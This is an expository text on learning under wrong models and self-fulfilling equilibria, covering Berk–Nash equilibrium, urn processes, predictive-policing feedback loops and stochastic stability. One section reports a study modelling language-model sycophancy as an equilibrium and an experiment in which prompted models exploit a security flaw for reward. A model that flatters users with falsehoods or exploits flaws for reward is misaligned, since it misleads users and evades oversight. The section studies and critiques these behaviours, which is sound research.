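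The bank's model could at least have represented the truth. Many learners work with a set of models that are all wrong, and Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016 to cover them. It is behaviour that is optimal under the best-fitting model in a possibly wrong model class, fitted to the data that the behaviour generates. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describe the loop as follows:

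1. The policy σ takes each action a with frequency σ(a), and reality produces outcomes y from the true distribution Q(y|a).
2. The learner fits its models Q_θ to these outcomes. The best-fitting θ has the lowest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ σ(a) E[log(Q(y|a)/Q_θ(y|a))], which measures how much less probable the model makes the data than the truth does. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that Bayesian beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting models even if all of them are wrong.
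3. The learner chooses whatever is best according to the fitted model.

The policy is an equilibrium if the third step leads back to it. The lender with three correct forecasts is also an example. It treats its borrowers' default rate as a fixed number that its interest rate does not affect. The best-fitting number after forecast p is f(p), so if the lender thinks it is best to price by its forecast, the Berk–Nash equilibria are at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9.

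In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a wrong model creates a trap. A worker chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and the task succeeds with probability 1/12, 1/2 or 9/10 respectively. A success pays the worker an amount equal to the effort, and effort costs half its level. After that cost, effort 2 earns 0.8 on average, while the other two levels average zero. The worker, however, overestimates the role of talent and believes the success probabilities are 1/3 + ψ, 1/2 + ψ and 2/3 + ψ, where ψ is an unknown skill between −1/4 and 1/4.

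A worker who makes no effort succeeds one time in twelve, which is exactly what the model predicts for a skill ψ of −1/4. At that skill, the model predicts that high effort would succeed only 5/12 of the time and lose 1/6 on average, so the worker keeps making no effort. A worker who makes high effort succeeds 90% of the time, concludes that ψ is 7/30 (about 0.23), and keeps making high effort. Both are equilibria. In the no-effort equilibrium, the model fits the observed data perfectly and is wrong only about effort levels the worker never tries.

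Other wrong beliefs survive plentiful data about every option. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this by adapting a 1991 example by Yaw Nyarko. At a price of 2, a seller sells 34 units on average, for an average revenue of 68. At a price of 10, the seller sells 2 units on average, for an average revenue of 20. The seller considers only straight demand curves that start between 33 and 40 units and fall by 3 to 3.5 units per unit of price. The curve that matches the true averages starts at 42 and falls by 4.

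If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting curve is 40 − 3a. This curve predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the higher price, so the seller raises its price and sells almost nothing. If it charged 10 for long enough, the best-fitting curves would predict revenue between 53.6 and 60 at a price of 2, and it would lower its price again, so neither price is an equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo show that the share of periods at the high price converges to 1/36, where the fitted curve predicts revenue of about 66.7 at either price. The seller eventually has records of thousands of sales at each price, yet it keeps returning to 10, which costs it 48 each time. It would stop if it averaged its past revenue separately for each price.

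### Which equilibria learning can reach

A learner will not necessarily settle on an action just because it is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues consider learners with finitely many actions and outcomes, and call an action a uniformly strict equilibrium if it is the only best choice under every belief confined to the models that best fit the data it produces. They prove that an action is a uniformly strict equilibrium exactly when, for any probability below 1, a learner whose beliefs start close enough to those models settles on the action with at least that probability. Learners settle on such an action because its expected payoff is clearly higher than that of any alternative when beliefs are near those models, and taking it produces data that tend to move beliefs back when they drift away. The theorem also covers patient learners, because experimenting looks unattractive to them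 once their remaining doubt is small enough.

The worker's bad equilibrium is uniformly strict, since only ψ = −1/4 fits the data best. The bank's is not, because its records contain no data on the new group and so are consistent with beliefs under which the bank would switch. The bank stays put only because its particular belief is pessimistic, and a report from another bank could lead it to switch. The worker's trap comes from a wrong model and is harder to escape, because a similar report might not help a worker who would attribute another person's success to greater skill.

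Sampling noise can prevent learning from settling at a less secure equilibrium. In a pricing example from Fudenberg and colleagues, customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks they run either from 0 to 8 or from 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy. The first model predicts 3/8 and the second 5/8, so they fit equally well, but 5 is the best price only under the second. Chance runs of few or many buyers keep pushing the seller's belief back and forth between the models, so the seller eventually becomes convinced of the first and cuts its price. The price therefore never converges to 5, even though 5 is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium.

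Fudenberg and colleagues also ask which equilibria a learner might reach from any starting belief that rules out none of its models. The worker can reach either one. An optimistic worker can have enough early failures to give up, and a pessimistic one can have enough early successes to keep trying. Both equilibria are also possible for a firm that wrongly assumes its rival's output does not respond to its own. In their example, the rival produces a high output two thirds of the time after the firm chooses low output and one third of the time after it chooses high output. High output earns the firm 2.33 on average and low output 1.83. But a firm that chooses low output expects its rival to produce high output just as often if it switches, so it calculates that high output would earn only 1.67 and keeps its output low.

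A learner's beliefs can keep it from reaching a good equilibrium. In another of their examples, a central bank should peg its currency to the dollar, because a peg would provoke a speculative attack only 10% of the time. But if the bank is sufficiently sure that the rate is 90%, it lets the currency float and so never learns the true rate, however patient it is.

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2019), in *Stability and Robustness in Misspecified Learning Models*, give criteria for beliefs instead of actions. They compare two possible states of the world, ω and ω′, by the average of

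(predicted probability under ω′ / predicted probability under ω)ᵖ

over signals drawn from the true distribution, for some positive p. If the average is below one, each new signal tends to lower the odds against ω, once those odds are raised to the power p. Suppose ω wins this comparison against every other state, with the same p, at all beliefs near certainty in ω. Then certainty in ω is locally stable, meaning that a learner who starts close to it converges to it with high probability. If some rival state fits better than ω throughout such a neighbourhood, beliefs always leave it. For convergence from every starting belief, they eliminate each state that some other state beats at all beliefs, then repeat the comparison using only beliefs about the survivors. If one state remains at the end, every learner arrives there.

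These comparisons must cover beliefs near certainty as well as certainty itself, because a learner who is almost sure may stop collecting information. In one of their examples, a person learns about her ability from feedback that takes effort to obtain. Suppose her true ability is 0.2, she thinks it might be 0.6, and the chance of praise is 0.30 plus her effort times her ability. She mistakes the 0.30 for 0.29, and so gives herself slightly too much credit for praise. At an effort of 0.1, the true chance of praise is 0.32. She would expect 0.31 if her ability were 0.2 and 0.35 if it were 0.6, so the true value fits better. At an effort of 0.02, the true chance is 0.304. She would expect 0.294 if her ability were 0.2 and 0.302 if it were 0.6, so the false value fits better.

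As she becomes more certain, she puts less effort into getting feedback, and her inflated view of her ability fits the evidence better. Frick and colleagues prove that such a learner ends up certain of the highest ability she considers possible, whatever her true ability and however small her bias. If feedback took no effort, she would learn the truth as long as her bias was small enough.

Small errors do far less damage when the learner keeps getting informative data. Frick and colleagues also consider a seller who misjudges how strongly price affects demand but learns the general level of demand. If the seller overestimates the effect of price by 10%, the price ends up about 5% too low.

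### Sycophancy as a Berk–Nash equilibrium

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In their model, an assistant either agrees with the user or corrects them. Raters reward agreement with probability p_S and correction with probability p_H. The assistant expects a reward with probability θ if it agrees and 1 − θ if it corrects, so it cannot represent a rater who usually rewards both. If it agrees in a share x of cases, the best-fitting value is

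θ = x·p_S + (1 − x)(1 − p_H),

and it prefers to agree whenever θ is above 1/2.

Suppose agreeing earns a reward with probability p_S = 0.6 and correcting earns one with probability p_H = 0.9. An assistant that always agrees learns θ = 0.6, so it expects corrections to be rewarded only 40% of the time, instead of 90%, and keeps agreeing. An assistant that always corrects learns θ = 0.1 and keeps correcting. Both habits are equilibria whenever both probabilities exceed 1/2. If both are below 1/2, the assistant alternates, because whichever action it takes makes the other look better. Honesty is the only lasting behaviour if p_H is above 1/2 and p_S is below it. An assistant that knew both probabilities would be honest whenever p_H exceeded p_S.

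Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, all released in 2024 or 2025. A simulated user stated a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose either AGREE or CORRECT. The researchers prompted it to maximise a user satisfaction score and to check the history for what earned rewards. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the model could see the previous ten. For each question, the researchers ran ten trials at each point on a 10-by-10 grid of reward probabilities, for a total of 50,000 interactions. They then counted the sycophantic answers in the final ten rounds of each run.

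The models behaved broadly as predicted. The median sycophancy rate was close to zero when only correction earned high reward, and close to 100% when only agreement did. When both earned high reward, runs under similar conditions ended very differently. When both earned low reward, the models switched between them most often.

In a second experiment, models could safely report a security flaw for 10 points or exploit it, which earned 100 points if undetected and lost 100 if caught. Exploiting is the better choice only if the chance of detection is below 45%. Models with an "overconfident" prompt exploited the flaw almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain, while those with a "pessimistic" prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system's safety depends more on its built-in beliefs than on the true risks.

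But the overconfident prompt told the model that the risk was below 10% and that it rarely updated this belief, "even after failures". A model that keeps exploiting the flaw under this prompt may just be following instructions. The experiment shows that a system prompt can override feedback, but it is weak evidence that a learner would form or keep such a belief on its own.

The sycophancy experiment is better evidence, since its prompt did not mention any belief about agreement, but it doesn't show that the models reason with the single parameter θ. A much cruder rule, repeating an action after a reward and switching after a failure, would produce a similar pattern. A model following this rule would switch in 80% of rounds with both reward probabilities at 0.2, but in only 20% with both at 0.8, so in the second case its last ten rounds would depend heavily on which action it was taking when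 they began. A greedy learner with separate and initially neutral estimates for the two actions could also get stuck on agreement if agreement was often rewarded, as the bank got stuck on its old customers. A sharper test would check whether a reward for correcting lowers the expected reward for agreeing, as it would with a single θ but not with separate estimates.

Neither experiment shows an equilibrium of training, because no model's weights changed. The models adapted to a short history in their prompts, and each result dropped out of that history after ten rounds. To show that sycophancy is an equilibrium of training, researchers would have to train copies of a model from honest and sycophantic starting points under the same rewards, let each copy generate its own data, and find that the honest and sycophantic copies don't converge. They would also have to change each copy's behavior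 slightly and see it return to what it was. The experiments of Xu and colleagues make such an equilibrium more plausible for systems that learn in context, but don't settle whether it exists for trained ones.

### How much exploration it takes

If a learner keeps separate records for each option, any fixed rate of exploration will eventually free it from a trap of missing data. If the bank gave one loan in a hundred to the new group, whatever its estimate, it would be sure to learn eventually that 60% of these loans succeed. But it takes about 100 loans to the group to tell 60% from 50% with reasonable confidence, and a bank that makes one loan a day would need 27 years to make that many.

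A learner that pools its records in a wrong model needs a minimum rate of exploration. Take the lender at 0.9, and suppose it prices a random share e of its loans as if its forecast were 0.1. Those borrowers default 10% of the time, but the lender adds them to the same average as everyone else. Its forecast p is then self-consistent if (1 − e)f(p) + 0.1e = p. Apart from the good solution at 0.1, this requires

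(1 − e)(p − 0.4)(0.9 − p) = e.

The product (p − 0.4)(0.9 − p) is never more than 1/16, so there are no other solutions once e exceeds 1/17. If the lender offers about 6% of its loans at the low interest rate, the bad equilibrium disappears, although the lender still doesn't understand why people default. At 5% there is still a bad equilibrium, with a forecast of about 0.75. If the lender recorded defaults separately for each interest rate, any positive share of low-rate loans would eliminate the bad equilibrium.

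The worker needs much more. High effort looks worthwhile once the estimated skill exceeds −1/6. If the worker makes high effort in a share e of tasks and none in the rest, the fit reaches that value when the pull of the failures, 0.6(1 − e), equals the pull of the successes, 1.6e. This happens at e = 3/11, or about 27%. With 10% exploration, the worker would see high effort succeed nine times out of ten and still estimate its success rate at 44%, because the model has to explain all those failures at zero effort with the same skill. The firm that ignores its rival's reactions would have to choose high output more than half the time before high output looked better. The sycophantic assistant, with reward probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, would have to correct users more than 20% of the time. (All these figures assume that the rate of exploration doesn't depend on how well the learner is doing.)

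No amount of exploration corrects the model. The worker who escapes to high effort still has the wrong theory of success, but the error happens to do no harm at high effort. The seller with prices of 2 and 10 gains nothing from exploring. If it tries the high price more than once in 36 periods, its fitted curve favours the low price, but each trial of the high price costs it 48.

Competition may not eliminate wrong models either. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies two groups of players with different models of the same game, where a group's success depends on its real payoffs. A wrong model can invade a population that has the right one. For instance, players who think the outcome depends only on their own strategy can act as if they had committed to it in advance, and well-informed opponents then adapt to them. In some pairs of models, each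 does better than the other when it is the more common one, so which model survives can depend on which had more followers at the start.

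## Learning with shrinking steps: early chance decides

A lender that averages its whole history gives the thousandth loan only a thousandth of the weight. Its forecast swings widely at first and hardly moves later, so one unlucky month at the start can matter more than an unlucky year a decade later. Noise can therefore move such a learner from one basin of attraction to another only for a limited time.

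### How an average follows a differential equation

Let pₙ be the lender's forecast after n loans, and let F(p) = f(p) − p be the gap between the true default frequency and the forecast. If the lender updates after every loan, its learning rule from before becomes

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ + aₙ(F(pₙ) + ξₙ₊₁).

Here aₙ is the step size and ξₙ₊₁ is the luck of the next loan, which averages zero. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied rules of this kind in 1951, as a way to find the root of a function from noisy measurements. The method is called stochastic approximation. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the usual conditions on the step sizes:

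Σ aₙ = ∞ and Σ aₙ² < ∞.

The first condition lets the learner travel any distance, however late it starts. The second keeps the total variance of the noise finite, because the variances of successive shocks add up and each is proportional to the square of its step. A running average, with aₙ = 1/n, meets both conditions, while a constant step size violates the second.

When the forecast is a running average, the combined effect of all random shocks after loan n has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.016 after 1,000 loans. A lender whose forecast is 0.1 at that point would need shocks adding up to 0.3, about nineteen standard deviations, to reach the border at 0.4.

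As the noise dies away, the forecast follows the differential equation dp/dt = F(p) more and more closely. The nth loan advances t by 1/n, so t grows like the logarithm of n, and each doubling of the lender's records advances it by the same amount. This makes averaging very slow. Near p = 0.1, F has a slope of −0.24, so the lender needs about 18 times as many loans to halve a small error.

Shrinking steps can also make exploration a very slow remedy. A lender that makes a random 6% of its loans at the low interest rate has no bad equilibrium, but its forecast has almost no drift near 0.65. According to the differential equation, if the lender averages all its data, its number of records must grow by a factor of more than 10⁶⁰ before its forecast falls from 0.9 to 0.4. With 10% exploration, the factor is still more than ten million.

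With one forecast and a continuous F, the learner always converges to a fixed point. With several parameters, the differential equation may have cycles, and Pemantle notes that a noisy learner can follow a cycle forever.

### Pólya's urn

The simplest example of early chance is an urn that George Pólya and Florian Eggenberger described in 1923. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

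The share of red balls settles down, but at a value that differs from one urn to the next. Every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. To see why, compare two orders in which the first three draws can produce two reds and a black:

- red, red, black: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- red, black, red: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

The third order also has probability 1/12, so the chance of exactly two reds is 1/4. The chances of no reds, one red and three reds are also 1/4 each. In general, after n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1).

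In the lender's terms, this urn has the response function f(x) = x. Every share is a fixed point and there is no drift, so the share stops wherever it is when the steps become too small to move it. *Non-Linear Urn Processes* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987) applies the urn to an industry that grows by spin-offs. If each region starts with one firm, every firm is equally likely to produce the next one, and new firms stay where their parents are, then regional shares settle at random values that have no geographical cause, though an observer might look for one.

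If each draw instead adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the share of red converges to one half in every run, because the response function now has a slope of 999/1,001 and crosses the diagonal only once. But halving an early imbalance takes more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws, so anyone watching the urn would think its limit was random.

### Several attracting points

Arthur and colleagues generalise the urn by letting the probability of adding a red ball be any function of the current share. Suppose, for example, that each new customer asks three existing users which of two technologies they have and buys the one that the majority uses. If a share x uses the first technology, the next customer buys it with probability

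f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

This S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1. The middle crossing repels and the other two attract, so early purchases determine which technology takes over the market. *Nonlinear Randomized Urn Models* (Laruelle and Pagès, 2013) finds a similar pattern in two-colour urns with a reinforced drawing rule. A convex rule can give two attracting equilibria with a repelling one between them, while a concave rule gives only one equilibrium.

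The learner has a positive probability of converging to each attracting fixed point that it can still get near at arbitrarily late times. Bruce Hill, David Lane and William Sudderth proved this for two-colour urns in 1980, and Benaïm (1999) proved a version for several dimensions in *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*. Even at a late time, a long enough run of chance outcomes can move the learner deep into any such point's basin, and the remaining noise may then be too weak to move it out. The lender meets the condition because default and repayment are both possible at every forecast.

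Suppose the lender's record starts with one default and one repayment, so it forecasts a default rate of 0.5. Without noise, the forecast would always end at the bad equilibrium, 0.9. With noise, the first three borrowers all repay with probability 0.25, which lowers the forecast to 0.2, and all default with probability 0.28, which raises it to 0.8. The lender's response curve stays within about five percentage points of the diagonal, so its early forecasts behave much like the share in Pólya's urn, which ends above 0.4 in 60% of runs. The lender should therefore end at the bad equilibrium in roughly 60% of runs and at the good one in the rest.

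Noise helps this lender, which started in the bad basin, but it can also do harm. By the same approximation, a lender that starts in the good basin with three defaults in ten loans ends at 0.9 in roughly a fifth of runs. If it starts with 30 defaults in 100 loans, the risk falls below 2%. A large initial record also makes the bad basin harder to leave. A lender that starts with 50 defaults in 100 loans has only about a 2% chance of reaching the good equilibrium. A developer who wants to avoid the bad equilibrium therefore needs a large initial record from the good basin and can't rely on noise instead.

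### Why a noisy learner leaves a border

A theorem by Pemantle gives conditions under which learning has zero probability of converging to a repelling equilibrium, such as the one at 0.4. The drift must point away from the equilibrium on both sides. Near the equilibrium, the average upward shock and the average downward shock must also both stay above some fixed positive size, before the step size scales them down.

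The lender satisfies this condition. At 0.4, a default gives an upward shock of 0.6 and happens 40% of the time, while a repayment gives a downward shock of 0.4 and happens 60% of the time, so the average shock is 0.24 in each direction.

The proof compares the remaining noise with the drift. At loan n, the remaining noise can move the forecast by an amount of order 1/√n. Once the forecast is that far from the border, the drift can carry it away before noise brings it back. The chance of this stays above some fixed positive number however large n is, so the forecast can't stay at the border forever.

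But leaving can take a long time. If the forecast is exactly 0.4 after 10,000 loans, it is typically only about one percentage point from 0.4 after a million. A bank could therefore stay near an equilibrium for as long as it exists, even though the theorem excludes that equilibrium as a limit.

Without the noise condition, the result can fail. Pemantle remarks that it is easy to construct a process that converges to a repelling point with positive probability. The theorem also doesn't cover the bank that makes no loans, because that bank gets no shocks. With several parameters, noise in an irrelevant direction isn't enough. *Phase transitions in non-linear urns with interacting types* (2020) explains that convergence to an attainable stable point typically has positive probability, while ruling out convergence to an unstable one usually requires a further check on the noise.

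Benaïm's results also exclude unstable cycles. *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (Faure and Benaïm, 2012) excludes a wider class of repelling sets and uses this to prove convergence in certain games where a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. These exclusions matter for self-fulfilling predictions because encouraging others to behave similarly can create several equilibria.

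A learner can still converge to a point that attracts from one side and repels on the other. The lender has such a point at 0.65 if it makes exactly one loan in 17 at the low interest rate. At that rate, the bad equilibrium and the border merge, and the drift is downward on both sides. A forecast falling from 0.9 may stop at 0.65, because the drift there becomes too weak to carry it past before the steps shrink.

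### Patrols that find crime where they look

Urn models have also helped explain a feedback loop in policing. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol, a program then used by the Los Angeles police, on drug crime in Oakland. The program kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the true crime rates.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball to decide where to go. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Patrols in this model affect which crimes enter the record, but not crime itself.

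If the two areas have the same crime rate, the process is Pólya's urn with some days skipped. The division of patrols settles at a random value, and no one can ever tell from the records that the rates are equal.

If the rates differ even slightly, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, a share x of balls for A means that the next recorded incident comes from A with probability

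0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)).

This is below x whenever both areas have balls, so A's share drifts to zero. Ensign and colleagues consider an allocation fair if it matches each area's share of crime, which would give A 47.6% of patrols. Noise can't make the allocation fair, because the only attracting equilibrium gives A no patrols.

The runaway is certain but can be very slow. A result in Pemantle's survey implies that the ratio of A's records to B's falls in proportion to the number of B's records raised to the power −1/11, so halving the ratio takes 2,048 times as many B records. A police force with nearly equal areas might therefore see a split much closer to Pólya's random division than to the theoretical limit. Ensign and colleagues saw the runaway within 1,000 days in simulations based on Oakland, but there the rates differed more and each old record had a 1% chance of disappearing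 every day.

Crime reports from residents reduce the problem because they also come from areas without patrols. In the Oakland comparison between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier area should get 56.7% of patrols. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it about 60% if reports and police discoveries have equal weight, which is a fairly modest error, but about 78% if reports have only a tenth of the weight. These figures assume that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and the researchers suspect this assumption makes the results look better.

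Their correction discards some of what officers find. An incident in an area enters the record only with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system drops 90% of the incidents found in A and 10% of those found in B. The chances of adding a record are then

- for A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)
- for B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

where λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. The factor x(1 − x) is the same in both, so the next record comes from A with probability λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B), whatever x is. The correction makes the response function flat, and the flat line crosses the diagonal only at the true share of crime. It is a variant of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from survey statistics, which gives each observation less weight the more likely it was to enter the sample.

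Ensign and colleagues applied the same filter to PredPol's input in 300 simulated runs of one year each. Patrol shares still fluctuated a lot, but around the correct share, whereas without the filter they varied widely between runs.

The filter needs some patrols in both areas and learns slowly when nearly all of them go to one. At a 99-to-1 split, it keeps only about 2% of the incidents that officers find. It also relies on officers finding crime at its true rate. If they search more aggressively in one area, the filtered records converge to the ratio of discoveries, which may be quite different from the ratio of crimes.

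### When there is only one place to go

In performative prediction, a learner with shrinking steps has no selection problem if its influence on the data is weak enough. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) studies two ways of training on one data point at a time. Greedy deployment puts the updated model into use after every data point, while lazy deployment updates a working copy on many data points before replacing the model in use.

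Both converge to the unique stable model when ρ = εβ/γ is below one, the same threshold as for retraining without noise. When ρ is at least one, gradient descent can fail for any sequence of positive step sizes, even when the learner sees the whole data distribution.

The learner's influence reduces the curvature that pulls it back, from γ to γ − εβ. In one example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the outcome has a mean of 10 + εθ after the learner announces θ, so the stable forecast is 10/(1 − ε), or 100 when ε = 0.9. A plain running average would then need 1,024 times as much data to halve its error, because the pull toward the stable forecast is only a tenth as strong as it would be without feedback. They compensate with steps about ten times as large, which still shrink in proportion to 1/n. The expected squared error then falls roughly as one over the number of deployments.

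Lazy deployment needs more data but fewer new models than greedy deployment. If the number of data points between deployments grows as the square of the number of deployments so far, lazy deployment takes about 100 deployments and up to a million data points to reach an expected squared error of 0.0001, ignoring constants. Greedy deployment takes about 10,000 of each. In experiments, greedy deployment did better when the learner had little influence, and lazy deployment did better when it had a lot. Lazy deployment also did much better in a credit-scoring simulation far beyond the threshold, where neither method has a guarantee.

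When there are several equilibria, batch size could also affect which one a learner reaches. A lender that starts at 0.5 and collects a very large batch before each new forecast stays close to the noiseless path, so it would nearly always end at 0.9. If it instead updates after every loan, early luck gives it a substantial chance of ending at 0.1. If it starts at 0.3, large batches would be the safer choice.

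### Learning to believe in sunspots

Economists use the same kind of differential equation to test whether people could learn an equilibrium. Suppose people forecast with a rule whose parameters are φ, and their behaviour then makes T(φ) the best parameters. An equilibrium is expectationally stable if solutions of dφ/dt = T(φ) − φ return to it after any small disturbance. When the rule is a single forecast, T is the response function f, so the lender's equilibria at 0.1 and 0.9 are expectationally stable and the one at 0.4 isn't.

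Equilibria that depend on sunspots can also pass the test. A sunspot is a signal that has no direct effect on the economy and matters only because people expect it to. *Learning to Believe in Sunspots* (Woodford, 1990) shows that learners who use stochastic approximation can converge to a sunspot equilibrium in a model of a monetary economy, even if they don't initially believe that outcomes differ much between sunspot states.

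For a simpler version, suppose the lender keeps separate averages for loans made on sunny and cloudy days, although the weather has no effect on anyone's ability to repay. Both averages start with one default and one repayment, so the lender initially treats sunny and cloudy days alike. Each average then has a roughly 60% chance of ending at 0.9 and a 40% chance of ending at 0.1. In about half the runs, the two averages end at different equilibria, so the lender charges different interest rates according to the weather, and the weather does predict default.

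Woodford's result is more surprising because his economy doesn't need two ordinary attracting equilibria to switch between. How widely it applies depends on the forecasting rule. Evans and McGough (2007), in *Representations and Sunspot Stability*, find that when people use a particular form of forecasting model, all sunspots are stable under learning if those with finitely many states are. In many applied models, however, sunspot equilibria are not stable under learning.

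Neither the learning rule nor its differential equation contains any measure of how good an equilibrium is. Suppose a second group of borrowers has the mirror image of the first group's response function, 1 − f(1 − p), with a border at 0.6 instead of 0.4. A lender that starts with one default and one repayment now reaches the good equilibrium in roughly 60% of runs and the bad one in 40%. In both groups, the same kind of noise keeps the lender from settling at the border, but the odds of reaching each attracting equilibrium depend on the response function and the starting record, not on which equilibrium is better for the borrowers.

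## Rare mistakes that never stop: stochastic stability in games

The lenders in the previous section eventually settled because each new loan counted for less than the last, and early luck decided where they settled. If the disturbances never weaken, a large enough cluster of accidents can always dislodge the learner from an equilibrium, and another can bring it back. The starting point then has no influence in the long run, and the question becomes how much time the learner spends at each equilibrium.

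*Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) defined stability for systems that face random shocks forever, and showed that it differs from being an attractor of the noiseless dynamics. Two later papers applied the idea to games with several equilibria. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studied a population in which successful strategies spread while some players switch at random. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) studied people who respond to an incomplete record of past play and occasionally make a mistake. In both models, when mistakes are rare but never stop, players typically spend almost all their time at just one equilibrium.

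The argument takes two limits in a fixed order. First, time goes to infinity while the mistake rate ε is held constant, which gives the long-run share of time the process spends in each state. Then ε goes to zero. A state is stochastically stable if its share stays above some positive number as ε shrinks. Within a single run, ε stays constant, unlike the lender's step size, which fell over time.

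### Ten hunters

Suppose ten hunters choose every day between hunting stag and hunting hare. A stag hunter who meets another stag hunter gets 4, but one who meets a hare hunter gets nothing. A hare hunter always gets 3. A depositor in a shaky bank has a similar choice. Leaving the money in pays best if the others do the same, but withdrawing it is safe.

Each hunter expects today's shares to be the same as yesterday's, counting their own action. If a share x hunted stag yesterday, the expected payoff from hunting stag is 4x, which beats the payoff of 3 from hare when x is above 3/4. The expected payoff from stag is 2.8 with seven stag hunters and 3.2 with eight. Without mistakes, eight or more stag hunters therefore lead everyone to hunt stag from the next day on, and seven or fewer lead everyone to hunt hare. The expectations that everyone will hunt stag and that everyone will hunt hare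 are both self-fulfilling, but all-hare is a bad equilibrium because everyone gets 3 instead of 4.

Now let each hunter do the opposite of what they intended with probability 0.01, independently of the others. To leave all-hare, at least eight hunters must make a mistake on the same day. The probability of this is

45 × 0.01⁸ × 0.99² + 10 × 0.01⁹ × 0.99 + 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁵,

where 45 is the number of ways to choose eight hunters out of ten. The expected wait is one divided by this probability, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ days.

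Leaving all-stag takes only three mistakes. The probability of exactly three is 120 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷, or about 1.12 × 10⁻⁴, and including the chance of more than three brings the total to 1.14 × 10⁻⁴. The expected wait is about 8,800 days.

The long-run odds follow from the fact that the two kinds of switch must alternate. Let h be the share of days on which the hunters intend to hunt hare and s the share on which they intend to hunt stag. Over a long period, switches in one direction are as frequent as switches in the other, so

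h × 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ = s × 1.14 × 10⁻⁴.

The ratio h/s is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, so the hunters intend to hunt hare on about 26 billion days for every day they intend to hunt stag. For a small mistake rate ε, the ratio is close to 120ε³/(45ε⁸), or (8/3)ε⁻⁵, so halving ε multiplies the odds in favour of hare by about 32. All-hare is the only stochastically stable state because the ratio grows without bound as ε approaches zero.

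If the hunters start by hunting stag, they do so for 24 years on average before their mistakes move them to the worse equilibrium, hunting hare. They then hunt hare for an expected 620 billion years before mistakes move them back.

### Resistances and trees

One comparison is enough to tell which of two equilibria is stochastically stable, but with three or more, we also need to know which equilibrium follows which. The general method has four steps.

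1. **Describe the perturbed process.** This is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present state and chance. As Betz and Le Roux (2015), in *Stable states of Perturbed Markov Chains*, list them, Young's theorem has three conditions. For every positive ε, the process must be able to get from any state to any other and must not be locked into a cycle of fixed length. As ε shrinks, its transition probabilities must approach those of the mistake-free process. And each transition probability must shrink like a constant times a power of ε. The first condition ensures that there is one long-run distribution, whatever the starting point.
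2. **Find the recurrent classes of the mistake-free process.** A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves once it has entered, and within which it can always get from any state to any other. The hunters have eleven states, one for each possible number of stag hunters, but only two recurrent classes, all-hare and all-stag.
3. **Find the resistance of each move between classes.** If a transition has a probability of roughly ε^r, its resistance is r. Resistances add up along a path, and the resistance between two classes is the total along the cheapest path. For the hunters, it is 8 from hare to stag and 3 from stag to hare.
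4. **Find the cheapest tree for each class.** Draw an arrow out of every class except one, so that the arrows lead from everywhere to that class, called the root. The cost of the tree is the sum of the resistances of its arrows.

By Young's theorem, the stochastically stable states are those in the recurrent classes whose trees have the lowest total resistance. The tree for all-hare is a single arrow from all-stag to all-hare and has resistance 3, while the tree for all-stag has resistance 8, so all-hare is stochastically stable.

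The reason is an older result, the Markov chain tree theorem. Under this theorem, a state's long-run share is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at that state, where each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. Each product is roughly a constant times ε raised to the tree's total resistance. When ε is small enough, the trees with the lowest total resistance dominate the sum, whatever the constants.

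Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, describes three conventions for owning property in a marriage: the woman owns everything, the man owns everything, or they own it jointly. A sole owner gets 5 and the partner gets 1, joint owners get 3 each, and couples who disagree get nothing. People propose whatever does best against the other sex's proposals from the last period, except that they sometimes make mistakes and tend to repeat their earlier choice.

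To count the mistakes, let there be 24 women and 24 men, and suppose that women own everything. If four women propose by mistake that the man should own everything, a man who makes the same proposal can expect 5 × 4/24, or 0.83. Keeping to the old convention is worth 1 × 20/24, which is the same. The men are now indifferent, so they may all switch, and the women will then follow. The same calculation gives every other resistance:

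- from one kind of sole ownership to the other: 4
- from either kind of sole ownership to joint ownership: 6
- from joint ownership to either kind of sole ownership: 9

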